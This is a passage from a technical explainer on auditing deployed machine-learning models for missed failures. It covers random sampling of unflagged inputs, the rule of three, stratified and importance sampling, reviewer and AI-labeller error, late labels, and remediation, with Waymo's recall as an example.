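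Checking predictions against later outcomes often overstates a model's performance, because outcomes are missing more often for the cases it missed. Suppose 1,000 patients have collapsed lungs and the model finds 800. If the hospital confirms the diagnosis for 90% of those 800 but only 20% of the other 200, its records contain 720 hits and 40 misses, and the model's recall appears to be 95% instead of 80%. The recorded diagnosis is also less independent of the prediction if the doctor who made it had seen the model's answer. To avoid both problems, a hospital can follow up a random sample of the patients the model cleared and hide the model's answer from whoever makes the final diagnosis.

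### Random audits

An audit of unflagged traffic, which is possible for any model, involves selecting some inputs that raised no alarm and having people establish the right answer for each. Counting what the monitor catches cannot replace this. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, it had found over 97% before any user complained, but added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Its parent company, Meta, estimates what it misses by sampling views of content and labelling what people saw.

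In the invented deployment, the original anomaly detector flags 1,000 inputs a day and catches 4 of the hidden subgroup's 400 errors. That leaves 396 subgroup errors among 99,000 unflagged inputs, or 0.4%. The chance that *n* random checks include at least one is

$$1 - (1-0.004)^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 750 checks. Those checks would contain about ten errors, only three of them from the subgroup, which is too few to show a pattern. It takes 2,500 checks to expect ten subgroup errors, and about 3,900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least ten. Even then the auditor has to notice what they have in common among some 40 scattered errors, which is where slice discovery comes in.

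An audit that finds nothing still gives information. If a failure occurs at rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* checks is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still give a clean audit at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: after *n* clean checks, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. With 750 clean checks the limit is 0.4%. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million inputs, the limit 3/*n* must fall to one in a million, so the audit needs three million clean checks. At one minute each, that is 50,000 hours of work. A single failure among them raises the requirement to about 4.7 million.

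Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the systems are known to fail independently. If two independent systems each fail once in 1,000 inputs, both fail together once in a million, and a few thousand checks are enough to test each system. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate how much data it takes to prove that the correlation between failures is low enough. For this example, their formula gives about 3.8 million checks at 95% confidence, which is at least as many as it takes to test for joint failures directly.

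The rule of three also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure they check. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to drug safety, advises readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. If reviewers recognize only 80% of failures, they need 3.75 million checks that find no failures, instead of 3 million, to put an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate.

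### Sampling more heavily where errors are likely

Auditors can find more errors with the same effort if they have some idea where to look. Suppose clustering has isolated 5% of the traffic, and this cluster contains the whole subgroup. The auditors check 500 inputs from the cluster and 500 from everything else. Ignoring the few inputs that raised alarms, the expected results are:

| | Inputs per day | Checks | Errors found | Inputs each check represents | Estimated errors per day |
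|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cluster | 5,000 | 500 | 44 | 10 | 440 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 500 | 5 | 190 | 950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 49 | | 1,390 |

About 40 of the 44 errors in the cluster belong to the subgroup, whereas 500 checks spread over all traffic would find about 2. This is stratified sampling. The raw error rate in the sample, 4.9%, is far too high because the auditors chose half of their cases from a bad area. Reweighting corrects it by dividing each error by the chance that the audit would select that input:

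$$\text{estimated error rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

Here *N* is the number of inputs, $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is an error and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that input $i$ is selected. That chance is 1 in 10 inside the cluster and 1 in 190 outside it. The result is the true rate of 1.39%.

A design that is good at finding the subgroup may measure the overall error rate less precisely. Each error found outside the cluster counts as 190 errors, so one more or fewer changes the estimate a lot. The standard error of the overall rate is 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for 1,000 random checks. The auditors have to decide whether finding the subgroup or measuring the overall rate matters more to them.

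Importance sampling gives each input its own chance of selection, usually based on the model's uncertainty. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined this with stratification on a private dataset in which the classifier erred on 0.44% of inputs. With 500 labels, the combination was about as precise as random sampling with 3,150, making it 6.3 times as efficient. Importance sampling alone was 4.2 times as efficient as random sampling, and stratification alone 2.6 times. The gains were smaller on other data, and the method loses its advantage when the scores are a poor enough guide to the errors. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling was slightly worse than random sampling for this reason, although the combination still helped.

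Scores are likely to be bad for embedded inputs. If the model is confident about the hidden subgroup, a sampler that favours uncertain inputs will rarely select its members. Suppose they have a tenth of the average chance of selection. An audit of 2,500 inputs would then contain about one subgroup error instead of ten, and reweighting would count that one as ten. The estimate would be right on average, but most audits would give a result far from the true value, and few would reveal the subgroup. Inputs with no chance of selection are a worse problem, because reweighting cannot account for them.

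Some of the checks must therefore always be random. If 500 of the 2,500 are, every input is at least a fifth as likely to be checked as it would be if all of them were random. Each audit then has an 87% chance of including at least one error from a new subgroup that nobody thought to look for, if that subgroup causes errors on 0.4% of traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily audit of a content platform that follows this principle. The platform's detection models can change an item's chance of being sampled but cannot exclude it, and reweighting keeps the estimates comparable when the detection thresholds change.

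A score learned from old errors may guide an audit less well on unfamiliar data, which is another reason not to rely on it. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to rank claims that two models had both accepted by how likely they were to be false. On familiar kinds of data, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly chosen claims. On unseen datasets, the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65.

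### Wrong labels and late ones

Reviewers make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most when failures are rare. If reviewers recognize a share *s* of the model's errors and wrongly mark a share *f* of its right answers as errors, the audit measures

$$p_{measured} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With *s* = 90% and *f* = 1%, the invented deployment's error rate looks like 2.2% instead of 1.39%. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the audit would measure 1.0%, nearly all of it reviewers' mistakes. If the auditors know *s* and *f*, they can solve the equation for *p*. They can also reduce the mistakes by using more than one reviewer. When Meta measures how often its removals are correct, for example, it may have two people label a sample and a third settle disagreements.

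Extra reviewers help little if they all make the same mistake as the model. This matters more now that language models do some of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content* reports that AI labels cut labelling time about fifteenfold and cost more than tenfold, at comparable quality, with continuing checks against a reference set. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would use AI to help measure violating content as well as remove it. Kim and colleagues found that a language model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks an answer as correct when it would have made the same error. If an AI reviewer in the invented deployment repeated 90% of the model's errors on the subgroup, an audit would estimate their rate at 0.04% instead of 0.4%. The reference set can reveal this only if it includes members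 of the subgroup, and its labels should come from a source other than the AI reviewer or the model.

Late labels cause a different error. Suppose half of a day's mistakes are found within a month and the rest within three. The error rate for month-old inputs will look like 0.7% when it is really 1.39%, and a chart of recent months will seem to show the model improving. A fair comparison measures each month's inputs at the same age, such as 90 days. Inputs that still have no label should be counted separately, because treating them as correct also understates the error rate.

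### From a finding to a fix

Once an audit or a check exposes a failing group, the operator should first limit the harm, because a permanent fix takes time. If they can recognize the group without knowing the right answer, they can stop using the model on those inputs or, if reviewers have the capacity, send them for human review. Otherwise, the restriction has to cover a wider set of inputs, such as every chest X-ray taken for a suspected collapsed lung.

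The next step is to collect new members of the group and split them into two sets, one for building the fix and one for testing it. The fix may be a detector for the group, a new assertion or retraining. Kang and colleagues used their assertions for retraining. When a vehicle vanished for one frame, for example, a program filled in the missing box from the neighbouring frames. Training on such corrections, with no new human labels, raised a video detector's average precision from 34.4 to 49.9. Accuracy on heart rhythms rose much less, from 70.7% to 72.1%.

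By the rule of three, if the retrained model makes no mistakes on a test of 300 new members of the hidden subgroup, its error rate there is probably below 1%, down from 40%. The operator also has to repeat the old tests and keep the subgroup's cases in the test set for every later version.

Waymo's documents give the dates of one such response:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2023 | Two cars hit the towed pickup, and Waymo informs the police |
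| 15 December | Waymo informs NHTSA |
| 20 December | Waymo begins to install corrected software |
| 12 January 2024 | All affected vehicles have the new software |
| 7 February | Waymo's safety board decides to file a recall report |
| 16 February | Submission date of the report |

An outsider can use the recall report to check the conditions under which the error occurred, the affected software version, the number of vehicles and the date by which all of them had the update. Waymo wrote that it had evaluated the new software, but outsiders can't judge how well the update works because the report includes no test results and no figure for how often Waymo's cars meet a vehicle towed this way, which the company calls "exceptionally rare".

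An outsider deciding whether the repair was finished would need those results, the rule that defines the failing group, the number of new cases in the test, and the errors on them before and after the fix. The equivalent record for an audit includes each input's chance of selection, without which nobody else can recompute the error rate, as well as the reviewers' disagreements and the number of labels still missing.
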